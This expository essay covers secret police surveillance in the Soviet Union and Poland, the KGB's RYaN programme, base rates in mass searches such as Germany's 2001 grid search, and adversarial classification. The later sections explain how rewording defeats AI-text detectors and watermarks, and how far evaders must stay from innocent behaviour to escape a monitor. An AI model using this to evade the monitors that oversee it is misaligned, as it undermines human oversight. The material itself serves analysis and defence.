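The authorities punished all three for it. The KGB arrested Kovalev that December, and a court sentenced him to seven years in labour camps and three in internal exile. Soon afterwards, officers searched Khodorovich's flat for seven hours, according to The New York Review of Books, and she later had to emigrate. Velikanova carried on until her arrest in 1979.

The *Chronicle* survived all of this, but with growing delays. In February 1981 officers seized issue 59 during a search, just before it was ready. An issue dated December 1981 reached Moscow readers in March 1983, and the last to circulate, dated June 1982, came out in summer 1983. After the KGB arrested its editor, Yury Shikhanovich, in November 1983, nobody managed to continue it. The KGB had taken 15 years to close the newsletter, even though it identified the first editor within six weeks.

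### Did surveillance drive Polish resistance underground?

Kovalev and his colleagues responded to surveillance by becoming more open. Many scholars of repression would instead expect people who can't safely protest to resist more quietly, such as by working slowly or only pretending to comply. The political scientists Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski tested this expectation on communist Poland in an article first published in 2021, and seemed to find the reverse. Their correction, *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2024), removes much of that result.

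Hager and Krakowski studied the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, in southern Poland. Archival lists showed how many secret police officers each municipality had in each year from 1945 to 1989, and only 49 municipalities ever had any. To measure protest, they counted 276 strikes by the independent trade union Solidarity and groups aligned with it between 1980 and 1986. Sabotage was harder to count, so they used records of Saturday work, which was officially voluntary but compulsory in practice. Officials recorded the value of this work from 1975 to 1979, and the researchers treated a low value per resident as a sign of shirking.

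Their panel model, which follows the same places over several years, can be written as

$$R_{it} = \beta S_{it} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*R* is the amount of protest or sabotage in municipality *i* in year *t*, and *S* is the number of officers. α covers everything about a municipality that stays the same over time, γ covers everything that affects all municipalities in a given year, and ε covers the rest. β, the coefficient of interest, is the change in resistance that goes with one more officer.

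Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest without α and γ, and 0.16 more with both terms included. (A standard deviation measures how widely the observations vary.) Each additional officer was also associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. The sabotage estimate leaves out α because including it would have left only two municipalities in the sample. It therefore compares different places, and places with officers may have differed in other ways that affected Saturday work.

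The police may also have sent more officers to places where they expected trouble. To deal with this, Hager and Krakowski used the presence of "spy priests" as an instrumental variable, a method Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch also used for East Germany. Spy priests were Catholic clergy whom the secret police recruited in the regime's early years and who then helped recruit other informers. Hager and Krakowski argue that it was nearly random whether a municipality got a priest whom the police could pressure, because the Church decided where priests served, usually to fill a vacancy.

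The calculation first predicts the number of officers in a municipality from its spy priests, then tests whether municipalities with more predicted officers had more protest or sabotage. It again assumes that the priests affected later resistance only through the number of officers.

The mistake was in the version with control variables, such as wealth and ethnic diversity. Hager and Krakowski had included these in the first stage but not the second. This amounted to assuming that a municipality's wealth could affect protest only by changing the number of officers, so the estimate for officers could include some of the effect of wealth.

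| Change that goes with one more officer, in standard deviations | Protest | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Panel data, simplest model | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Instrumental variable with controls, as first published | +0.154 | −0.128 |
| Instrumental variable with controls, corrected | +0.038 (not significant) | −0.171 |

The corrected protest estimate has a standard error of 0.050, so the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of about 0.14, including the 0.09 from the simplest model. After the correction, this method can't detect an effect of surveillance on protest, but it doesn't rule one out. Hager and Krakowski point out that the sample is small and that they have other evidence. The corrected sabotage effect is larger than before and still significant. But in a further check that used compromising information on priests as the instrument, neither effect was significant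 after the correction.

The corrected results still count against the belief that surveillance drove resistance underground. If it had, there should have been more shirking where there were more officers, but there was less. The results no longer give good support to the claim that surveillance led people to protest.

Saturday work is a questionable measure of underground resistance, however, because managers circulated attendance lists. The officials who recorded the value of the work may also have been keener to report good results with a secret police officer in town. Hager and Krakowski prefer the explanation that protest movements kept their members from sabotage to avoid giving the government an excuse for violence. They have good examples of this from Solidarity, but Solidarity was founded in 1980 and the sabotage figures end in 1979. Earlier opposition groups may have done the same,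 though they were much smaller. Fear is a simpler explanation, but the researchers note that their interviewees did not mention fear, and that sabotage was also lower where officers had no instructions to look for it.

Their case for a link with protest also draws on 62 testimonies by dissidents, in which anger is the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. Some also describe how newcomers had to prove they were not informers, since anyone might be one, and a risky public act was good proof. Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977 without knowing that it was home to an opposition group. The members suspected him of being an agent and admitted him after he agreed to take part in a public hunger strike. At the university in Katowice, an independent students' association decided to act in the open, and the secret police acknowledged in their briefs that informers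 there had become less important. These accounts come from people who resisted, and people whom surveillance frightened into silence are less likely to have left a testimony.

### Evidence that secret police did suppress opposition

Non-democratic countries tend to have less protest when they have a secret police force. Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024), in *Preventing Dissent*, recorded which of 111 such countries had one in each year from 1962 to 2010, and compared this with a protest score that combines eight existing datasets. Having a secret police force lowered the score by 0.27, more than Poland's score fell when it left communism in 1990. The comparison is mainly between years with and without such a force in the same country, so lasting differences between countries can't explain the result. When they compared only years under the same regime, the estimate became less precise.

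This doesn't contradict even the original findings from Upper Silesia. Every municipality there lived under the same secret police, so comparing those with more and fewer local officers reveals little about what would have happened without the force. Choulis and colleagues also counted an agency as secret police only if it used violent methods such as arbitrary arrest and torture, so they can't separate the effect of surveillance from that of violence. Rulers may also have set up or abolished secret police when protest was about to change for other reasons.

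Poland's campaign against the Catholic Church suggests that quiet infiltration could work without much violence. From 1949 the government organised sympathetic clergy as "Patriot Priests", aiming to recruit about a tenth of all priests. Monika Nalepa and Grigore Pop-Eleches studied the results in *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (2022), using seven opinion surveys from 1985 to 1989. In their earlier draft, *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration* (2019), they found no sign that people in heavily infiltrated districts went to church less or that churchgoers there trusted the Church less. But churchgoing did less to turn people in those districts against the communists. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation and was clearest among people born before 1950, who were old enough to have attended church during the campaign.

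Parishioners apparently did not adapt, and Nalepa and Pop-Eleches infer that most did not know which priests were infiltrators. They may be right about individual priests, but the campaign itself was hardly secret, since the Patriot Priests published their own periodicals and the Vatican excommunicated some of their leaders.

These findings also raise a problem for the study of Upper Silesia, whose instrument assumes that recruited priests affected resistance only through the secret police. If the priests also made churchgoers less hostile to the regime, that assumption fails. Hager and Krakowski checked for this in neighbouring Lower Silesia and found that towns closer to the spy priests' parishes had no more or less protest. But this is a weak test of how a priest's preaching could affect his own parish.

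After Solidarity's rise, the Polish authorities lost confidence in their informers. They realised that relying only on secret police reports had left them unprepared for unrest, so they set up the polling centre that produced these surveys.

Bulgaria's leaders seem to have been better informed. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov used the country's archives to challenge the view that dictators can't know what their subjects think because everyone is afraid to say it, an idea related to Kuran's preference falsification. According to Matovski's (2024) review of *Dictatorship and Information*, Dimitrov found that Todor Zhivkov, who led Bulgaria until 1989, was very well informed. Zhivkov knew that citizens were discontented and that members of the Politburo were plotting to remove him, but he couldn't stop them. The plotters had also been reading the security services' reports, and the news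 of growing discontent gave them the courage to act. Dimitrov concludes that such governments depended on providing the welfare their citizens had come to expect, and that no amount of surveillance could make up for failing to provide it.

### RYaN and the reports Moscow wanted

In Dimitrov's account, the secret police told the leadership an unwelcome truth. The KGB's RYaN programme (a Russian abbreviation for a nuclear missile attack) is a well-known example of the opposite. In 1981 Andropov told KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, and ordered stations abroad to look for signs of it. These included lights burning late in government buildings, unusual movements by senior officials and blood drives. By the later 1980s the list had grown to nearly 300 signs.

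The KGB also used a computer model to score the balance of power. According to a 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board, the model rated Soviet strength against an American score of 100, and Soviet analysts thought their country was reasonably safe at 60 or above. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

Most of what is known about the collectors comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he thought the exercise a waste of time, but that such orders were not open to discussion. The score could therefore rise because Moscow was asking for more signs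 of danger, even if the danger itself had not grown.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In a familiar account, RYaN helped convince Soviet leaders that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, might be cover for a real attack. The American reviewers took that danger seriously. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that the Soviet side watched the exercise calmly. The historian Vojtech Mastny had questioned the scare earlier. If they are right, RYaN did not bring the world close to war in 1983, but Gordievsky's account of what officers reported could still be accurate. That account mainly concerns one station, and he gave it after changing sides.

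## Why does a search for rare offenders flag mostly innocent people?

The KGB's RYaN programme looked for signs of a nuclear attack that, as far as anyone knows, nobody was preparing, so every sign its officers reported was a false positive. Similarly, when offenders exist but are very rare, most of the people a monitor flags will be innocent, even if it is seldom wrong about any one person.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

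Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are real, follows from three other numbers. Call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*. The real cases that the monitor flags make up a share *sb* of everyone watched. The innocent make up 1 − *b*, and the monitor flags a share *f* of them, so the false flags come to *f*(1 − *b*). Dividing the real flags by all the flags gives

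$$PPV = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for updating a probability in the light of evidence. The same rule in terms of odds is easier to use in one's head:

$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{s}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

The last fraction is the odds that someone picked at random is a real case. A flag multiplies those odds by *s/f*, which is how many times more often the monitor flags a real case than an innocent person. If the odds start out very low, they may stay low even when *s/f* is large.

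Suppose 100 people in a country of 80 million are plotting an attack, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 99 of the plotters. It also flags 1 percent of the other 79,999,900 people, which is 799,999. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 99, but those odds start at about 1 to 800,000, so only about one flagged person in 8,000 is a plotter.

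If the plotters adapt and sensitivity falls to 20 percent, the monitor flags 20 of them instead of 99. Innocent people have no reason to change their behaviour, so all 799,999 false flags remain, and only one flag in 40,000 is real. The total number of flags falls by just 79, or about a hundredth of one percent, so an operator who tracked only that total would not notice that the monitor was now missing four fifths of the plotters.

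The same monitor does much better when the conduct is common. The false positive rate is 1 percent throughout this table.

| Base rate | PPV at 99% sensitivity | PPV at 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 800,000 | 0.012% | 0.0025% |

For half the flags in the bottom row to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 800,000, roughly 8,000 times lower than 1 percent. A threshold high enough to achieve that rate would miss any plotter who did not score higher than almost everyone else in the country.

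The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). An intrusion detection system reads a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the detector caught all 20, it would have to raise no more than about ten false alarms a day, or one per 100,000 innocent records, for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks.

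### The German search for sleepers

Several of the men behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 had lived in Hamburg. German police suspected that more "sleepers", terrorists who live quietly until they are needed, were in the country. Eight days after the attacks, the authorities in Berlin and Hamburg ordered a *Rasterfahndung*, or grid search, in which police compare the files of many organisations by computer to pick out people with certain characteristics. The other states joined in, three of them after hurriedly giving their police the legal power to run such searches.

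The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) later evaluated the search in a classified report, which is the basis for Martina Kant's *Nothing doing?* (2005). Kant, an editor of a civil liberties journal, firmly opposed the search, but most of the figures come from the police.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| People whose data the police collected | about 8.3 million |
| Records that matched the profile | 31,988 |
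| Raw matches between these records and other files | 101,314 |
| Identities left after checking by hand | 3,450 |
| Records marked as possible suspects | 1,926 |
| People examined individually, after removing duplicates | 1,689 |
| Sleepers identified | 0 |

The profile came from what the security services knew about the Hamburg group around Mohammed Atta. It covered men aged 18 to 40 who were Muslim, were or had been students, lived in Germany legally, and came from one of 26 mostly Muslim countries or had no known nationality. State police forces searched the files of residents' registration offices, universities and the Central Register of Foreigners for such men. The data on religion distinguished only Catholic, Protestant and "other", so the police had to use "other" in place of Muslim.

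Nearly 32,000 records were too many to investigate, so in March 2002 the BKA began comparing them with 96 more datasets, which held about 4 million entries. These included lists of people with pilot's licences, users of flight simulators, drivers licensed to carry dangerous goods, and staff of airports and nuclear power stations. Two records matched if they shared a date of birth and at least two parts of a name. State police then sorted the matches by hand.

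More than four fifths of the 1,926 marked records came from two sources. The Goethe Institutes, where many foreign students earn the German certificate they need for university, supplied 825. Almost any innocent foreign student might be in those files, so appearing there can hardly have raised the odds that someone was an offender. Another 744 came from the police's own databases, but nearly all of those entries dated from after 11 September, so they may reflect police attention to Muslim men in those months as much as anything the men had done.

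The BKA acknowledged that its search criteria were too broad and badly defined, which it blamed on time pressure. It also reported that some files had no dates of birth and that names appeared in several spellings. The requirement that a man live in the state that held his data worked badly for students, many of whom lived in one state and studied in another. Some organisations handed over their entire databases unsorted. Comparison data arrived at the same time as data for security checks, and eventually nobody knew exactly who had delivered what, or why. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the search and the enquiries that followed took nearly 400 officers away from other work.

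Cleaner files would have saved much of this work, but the search would still have flagged mostly innocent people. Suppose that ten of the 8.3 million people had been sleepers, that all ten had fitted the profile, and that every register had been perfect. Only about one in 3,200 matching records would then have belonged to a sleeper.

There may also have been no offenders to find. In that case every match had to be false, and no improvement to the search could have changed the result. If there were some, they may have been outside the profile, among the roughly 30,000 records that the later comparison set aside, or among the 1,689 men officers examined and let go. It's impossible to tell which of these is true from the search's results alone.

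Police and interior ministers continued to defend the method, saying that its deterrent effect and the pressure of the investigation had unsettled fundamentalist groups. This may be true, since a search can frighten guilty people without flagging any of them. But Kant traces the claim to a 2002 police journal article, published before the BKA had finished comparing its files, and she reports no evidence for it from inside such groups. Even if the search did unsettle known groups, that would not show that it deterred sleepers, whom the police had not found.

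### The ruling of 2006

A Moroccan student at Duisburg University, born in 1978, challenged the search in court. In North Rhine-Westphalia, where he lived, the police had received about 5.2 million records and kept 11,004. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) held, by six votes to two, that the lower courts had violated the student's right to decide how his personal data was used. The judges upheld the state's police law, but ruled that police may conduct such a search only if specific facts point to a danger to something as important as human life or the security of the state. A general threat of terrorism, like the one that had existed since 11 September, was not enough to justify a search.

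The judges noted that the search had not exposed a single sleeper. They objected to it because nothing connected the people searched with any danger, and because a search aimed at foreign Muslims could stigmatise them. The false positives were not among their reasons for ruling against it. They said a method can be suitable even if it affects a great many people and produces useful intelligence in comparatively few cases.

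By their account, the criteria were so vague and the search so weak for the same reason, which is that the police assumed a sleeper behaves exactly like everyone else. If that is right, he has adapted before the search begins and watching his behaviour can't expose him, so the police have to rely on age, sex, religion and origin. These are hard to change, like the family backgrounds the KGB once relied on, but tens of thousands of innocent people share them.

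Justice Haas, one of the two dissenters, thought the majority had exaggerated the harm. She argued that people had already disclosed most of these data to the authorities, and that someone whose record is one of millions remains anonymous in practice. She also objected that waiting until a danger was present would make the method useless. Her argument about anonymity is good for the millions of records that the police deleted, but weaker for the men whom officers summoned or whose employers they questioned. Haas added that the comparison would not change people's behaviour. She meant ordinary citizens, but anyone who also claims that the search deterred terrorists has to explain why it would affect only terrorists.

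### Why did the Frankfurt search of 1979 do better?

The BKA once had a much better reputation for such searches. In the 1970s its president, Horst Herold, used computers against the Red Army Faction (RAF), a left-wing terrorist group whose members hid in ordinary rented flats. According to a birthday tribute to Herold, a police search of the whole Frankfurt region in February 1979 left two people, one a wanted drug dealer and the other Rolf Heißler, a wanted RAF member. The German weekly Jungle World quotes this account to mock it.

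*Kommissar Computer* (Hartung, 2010) explains that the police began this search with a large set of records and deleted everyone they thought they could rule out, such as people who had registered their address or who paid for electricity by bank debit. *Die Implementation der Rasterfahndung* (Pehl, 2008) reports that investigators had noticed that RAF members rented flats for limited periods and that the electricity bill was paid in cash under a false name or through the landlord. The police therefore looked for flats where the registered resident and the person paying the bill did not match.

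If the region had, say, a million adults, and the drug dealer counts as the one false positive, then the false positive rate was one in a million. The 2001 profile matched about one record in 260. The rates differ mainly because the searches used different kinds of traits. A fugitive needs somewhere to live and has a strong reason to keep his name out of the records, and few other people have both. That trait came from the act of hiding rather than from terrorism, which would explain why the search also found a drug dealer. The 2001 profile used traits such as being a student from Morocco, which is not part of planning an attack.

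The police also knew in 1979 that RAF members were in hiding somewhere, whereas in 2001 they were guessing that sleepers existed.

Other searches of the period combined the two kinds of trait. When heroin from East Asia flooded the market in 1977 and 1978, the BKA obtained the names of Chinese and Malaysian passengers who travelled alone, took a roundabout route to Amsterdam and flew back soon afterwards. According to an account Pehl cites, this search led to 350 arrests. Nationality alone would have picked out many tourists and business travellers, so the odd itinerary probably did the most to narrow the list. But the number of arrests doesn't show how many innocent passengers the police stopped.

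The Frankfurt search is limited evidence. The story comes from an admirer, who also called it the only search of its kind under Herold. Pehl, however, describes comparisons of this type in several cities and says that the police's grid searches had mixed success. Volker Speitel, a former RAF member whom Hartung quotes, wrote in 1980 that computerised searches endangered the group by making the police less visible, not through their practical results. He thought that without computers the police would have made more mistakes, and that action against the wrong people would have caused wider outrage.

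A short final list also doesn't show that the search had high sensitivity. When a search works by exclusion, one wrong assumption about the fugitives removes them along with everyone else. If five RAF members in the region had managed to look like ordinary customers, the police would still have ended up with the same two names.

Herold defended the method in an interview in CILIP's *Informationstechnologie contra Datenschutz* (1984), calling it the only kind of police search that keeps uninvolved people out, because the computer erases their records before an officer sees their names. Hartung objects that the police must still hold the full set of records at the start, when everyone in it is a potential suspect. Herold's argument is fair about what officers see, but it depends on the police deleting what they say they delete.

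By then he was complaining that such searches had stopped because data protection officials had turned the public against them. In *Südfrüchte im Stahlnetz*, Bergien (2018) describes how a public conflict in 1978 and 1979 led to substantial limits on the data that other authorities passed to the police. It is therefore hard to know how long the method would have kept working once its targets had read about it.

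### When is it enough to rank people?

Nobody proposes to arrest 800,000 people because a computer flagged them. Defenders of mass searches can argue that a monitor only has to rank cases so that investigators know where to look first, and that a low positive predictive value is then not a strong objection.

A search that flags mostly innocent people can still be useful. In 1977 the Red Army Faction kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the West German employers' association, and its couriers posted letters at the Gare du Nord in Paris. Police registered everyone between 20 and 35 who took the night trains to Paris, about 3,000 people. Pehl recounts that ordinary detective work then identified two couriers among them. Only about one name in 1,500 was a real case, but the list was short enough to work through, and officers could look beyond it for facts connecting each passenger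 to a known crime.

The 2003 list was shorter, at 1,689 people, but officers had much less to check, because they knew of no particular act that a sleeper would have committed. A sleeper who really lived like any other student would probably also seem like one in an interview.

The harm that checking does to the people flagged also matters. An officer can often settle a face recognition alert by looking at someone's papers. An investigation that involves watching a man's acquaintances and questioning his employer harms him considerably, even if it clears him.

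Even a monitor with a high ranking score can produce a list too long for police to check. With an AUROC of 0.99, an average of 1 percent of innocent people still rank above each plotter, which is about 800,000 people in a country of 80 million. If police can examine only 1,700 people, they will find only the plotters who rank in the top 0.002 percent. Some plotters may rank that high, since the 1 percent is only an average, and catching a careless few may be worth the effort. But plotters who have adapted to the monitor are the least likely to be near the top.

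Further checks can make up for a poor first one if their errors are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails one check is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the next. Suppose the police apply three such checks, each with 99 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate. The first flags 800,000 innocent people, the second leaves 8,000 of them, and the third leaves 80, while about 97 of the 100 plotters remain. If the plotters have adapted only to the first check, about 20 of them remain, which would still be a very good result for the police. If they have adapted to all three, and each check catches only 20 percent of the plotters who reach it, the police are left on average with the same 80 innocent people and less than one plotter.

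## How far does a classifier's accuracy fall when its targets adapt?

The plotters who cut a monitor's sensitivity to 20 percent by adapting were hypothetical, but researchers have measured such falls in experiments with spam filters, image classifiers and malware detectors. The results range from almost no loss of accuracy to failure on every case, and much of the difference comes from whether the classifier or its targets changed last.

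### Spam filters and the game against the spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes evasion as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The spammer gains from each spam email that gets through, but loses something with each change he makes to it. He looks for the changes that get an email past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than his expected gain. He won't change an email so much that it no longer sells his product.

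The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words. The researchers tested it on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate.

| | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate emails blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, spammer does not adapt | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adapts | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the spammer | 93 | 0 |

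Sensitivity fell from 80 percent to zero and then recovered completely. The improved filter worked out, for each incoming email, which spam emails the spammer would have turned into it. If *A*(*x*) is the disguised version of a spam email *x*, the probability of seeing an email *x′* from a spammer is

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The classifier therefore treats an innocent-looking email as suspicious if many likely spam emails would look like it once disguised. An email that resembles old-fashioned spam counts as less suspicious, because a spammer would have disguised it, which is why the false positives disappeared too.

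The recovery depends on generous assumptions. The filter's designers knew the spammer's costs and method exactly, while he believed he still faced the ordinary filter. When the spammer was allowed a different set of changes, he got 408 emails past the ordinary filter and 164 past the improved one, so anticipating him recovered only part of the loss.

The spammer also knew everything about the ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to attack them.

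When Dalvi and colleagues had the spammer and the filter take turns adapting over many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Changes that got spam through in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they then stopped counting as signs of spam. The filter designed to anticipate the spammer did much better than the ordinary one in every round, but an operator who measured its performance only once would have seen one of the two levels.

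### What it costs to move the threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models targets that can adapt after seeing what the classifier does, as a spammer can with a filter. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" then decides whether to change before the classifier judges him. He gains 2 units from being accepted instead of rejected, so he never makes a change that would lose him more than that. The Jury knows this and chooses its classifier accordingly.

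Suppose a monitor gives people whole-number scores and flags everyone at 10 or above. People are willing to lower their scores by up to 2 points to avoid being flagged. Someone at 11 can drop to 9 and escape, but someone at 12 doesn't try, because a score of 10 would still be flagged. If the operator lowers the threshold to 8, someone at 10 or 11 can no longer escape.

The hypothetical monitor from earlier scored 100 guilty and 900 innocent people, and flagged 80 of the guilty and 45 of the innocent. Suppose 40 of those 80 guilty people scored 10 or 11, and another 90 innocent people scored 8 or 9.

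| | Guilty flagged | Innocent flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 10, nobody adapts | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Threshold 10, the guilty adapt | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Threshold 8, the guilty adapt | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| Threshold 8, everyone adapts | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Lowering the threshold catches the evaders again. If innocent people don't know about the change or don't respond to it, the monitor now flags three times as many of them. If they do respond, its accuracy returns to exactly what it was before anyone adapted, but 90 innocent people have had to change their behaviour to avoid a flag, and an operator who looked only at accuracy would miss this.

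Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, defined a classifier's social burden as the average cost that people who deserve a favourable decision must incur to get one. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, any classifier more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a greater burden. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), an institution raises its threshold from 50 to 52 to keep out people who are gaming it, so qualified people at 50 and 51 have to make an extra effort. Milli and colleagues add that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that this gap grows as the institution becomes more accurate. They recommend that institutions consider thresholds between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one, accepting some gaming to reduce the burden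 on honest people.

In the example, the guilty and the innocent are both willing to lower their scores by 2 points, though real offenders often have more at stake. If the guilty were willing to lower theirs by 4 points, the threshold would have to drop to 6 to catch the same 80, and still more innocent people would be above it. But adapting can instead be harder for offenders than for innocent people, and a monitor holds up best when it looks for behaviour that offenders can't easily give up. The Red Army Faction's members could have registered their flats and paid by bank debit, but that would have been very risky for fugitives.

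Finding the best threshold is easy when a monitor uses a single score, but real monitors combine many kinds of behaviour, and some take more effort to change than others. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best classifier when the effort depends in a simple way on where someone starts and ends up. They also proved that when effort can vary in any way, even getting close is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also studies a more modest goal, a classifier that small adjustments can't improve.

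Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed how hard each kind of change would be for a spammer, then deliberately made the guesses wrong. Despite those errors, their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming. This is encouraging for operators who know roughly how hard evasion is, but the study used a formula to simulate the spammers' responses and did not observe real spammers reacting to the classifier.

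An operator could instead keep the rule secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models the case where people have to estimate the rule from whatever data they can get. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting solution, because information leaks out and outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces.

### A limit on every detector

If offenders can make enough changes, they may become so similar to everyone else that no threshold separates the two groups. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) calculated how similar the groups must be for this to happen in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They were studying how to tell AI-written text from human writing, but their theorem holds for any two groups.

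The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap, across all patterns a monitor could look for, between how often evaders and innocent people show a pattern. It is 0 if the two groups behave identically and 1 if their behaviour never overlaps.

Whatever makes a monitor flag someone is itself a pattern. So the share of evaders it flags can exceed the share of innocent people it flags by at most TV. With *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate,

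$$s \le f + TV$$

AUROC is the area under the curve of *s* against *f*. The highest possible curve starts at TV, rises in step with *f* and stops at 1. The area under it is

$$AUROC \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.1, the cap is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than chance.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate |
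|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters more in a search for rare offenders. If one person in 1,000 is an offender, TV is 0.1 and the false positive rate is 1 percent, only about one in 90 people flagged by even the best possible monitor would be an offender. Catching 90 percent of offenders at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89, so the two groups would have to behave very differently.

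A sleeper who behaves just like everyone else, as the German judges imagined him, has a TV of zero. But TV depends on what the monitor observes, and another source of information can raise it but can't lower it. Someone preparing an attack may have to buy materials or meet accomplices, and if the monitor can see that, he can't reduce TV to zero without giving up the plan.

The theorem limits how well any detector can perform, and real detectors can do much worse than that limit. Sadasivan and colleagues had a program reword AI-written news articles several times and tested different detectors on the results. For a detector that looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical signature that a developer builds into a model's output, sensitivity fell from 99.3 to 9.7 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate. For a detector trained on examples of AI text, it fell from 100 to 60 percent. Human raters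 gave only about 70 percent of the reworded passages high marks for preserving the content.

A third kind of detector, which needs no training on examples, fell from an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.252. This is far below chance, so the detector usually ranked the reworded text as more human than the human text. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.748, which by the theorem is possible only if TV was still at least 0.29. The reworded text therefore still differed substantially from human text, and an operator who noticed that the ranking was reversed could use that difference until the evaders changed again.

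Sadasivan and colleagues expect the ceiling on detection to fall as language models come closer to human writing. In their estimates, larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a smaller total variation distance from human text than smaller versions. This evidence is limited because they had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups and ignore differences within each group to make the calculation possible.

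### When do more observations help?

The ceiling applies to one observation, such as a single essay or a single day's activity. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that operators can often collect many. A social network that wants to know whether an account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the observations are independent, the TV between two whole series of them approaches 1 as the series get longer, however small the difference in each. The number needed to reach a given AUROC is of the order of

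$$n \approx \frac{1}{TV^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-AUROC}$$

Suppose innocent employees log in at night on 50 percent of days and evaders on 60 percent, so that the total variation distance (TV) between the groups is 0.1 for a single day. After one day, the AUROC is only 0.55. After 100 days, it is about 0.92, but a monitor with a false positive rate of 1 percent would still catch fewer than 40 percent of evaders. After 400 days, that monitor would catch about 95 percent. After 900 days, a monitor could catch about 90 percent with a false positive rate of one in a million, the kind of rate a search for rare offenders needs.

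The number of observations a monitor needs is inversely proportional to the square of the total variation distance (TV) between an evader's behaviour and that of innocent people, so an evader who halves this distance makes the monitor wait four times as long. To stay hidden through 10,000 independent observations, he would have to keep the distance to about 1 percent in each one. Long surveillance therefore constrains someone who has to keep offending much more than someone who only has to act once.

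The calculation assumes that every innocent employee has the same 50 percent rate of night logins, but in reality some work late and others never do. Suppose that innocent employees' rates vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 16 points, and that evaders' rates vary just as much around 60 percent. With unlimited observation, the monitor could measure everyone's rate exactly, but its AUROC would still level off at about 0.67, because many innocent employees log in at night more often than many evaders.

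In statistical terms, the observations are no longer independent, because knowing what someone did on Monday helps to predict Tuesday. If any two observations of the same person have a correlation of *r*, then *n* of them are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/*r*. In the example *r* is about 0.1, so even an endless series is worth only ten independent days. A monitor that faces a TV of 0.1 needs at least a hundred. As a rough rule, observations are too dependent to rescue a monitor once their correlation exceeds the square of TV, here 0.01.

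Chakraborty and colleagues also extended their theorem to dependent observations. They assume that a text divides into independent groups of sentences, for example by topic, and show that the number of sentences needed grows with the size of the groups and with how strongly the sentences in each group depend on one another. They conclude that detection remains possible for any TV above zero. This is fair for an account that posts on many unrelated subjects, but a person with fixed habits doesn't keep producing independent groups.

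*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) models innocent writers as a family of distributions instead of one. Under that model, a detector can reduce its false positives only so far. The paper compares judging a single essay to checking who wrote a text without any earlier sample of that person's writing. An earlier sample would help because the monitor could compare people with their own past writing, but it would catch only those who changed after the monitoring began.

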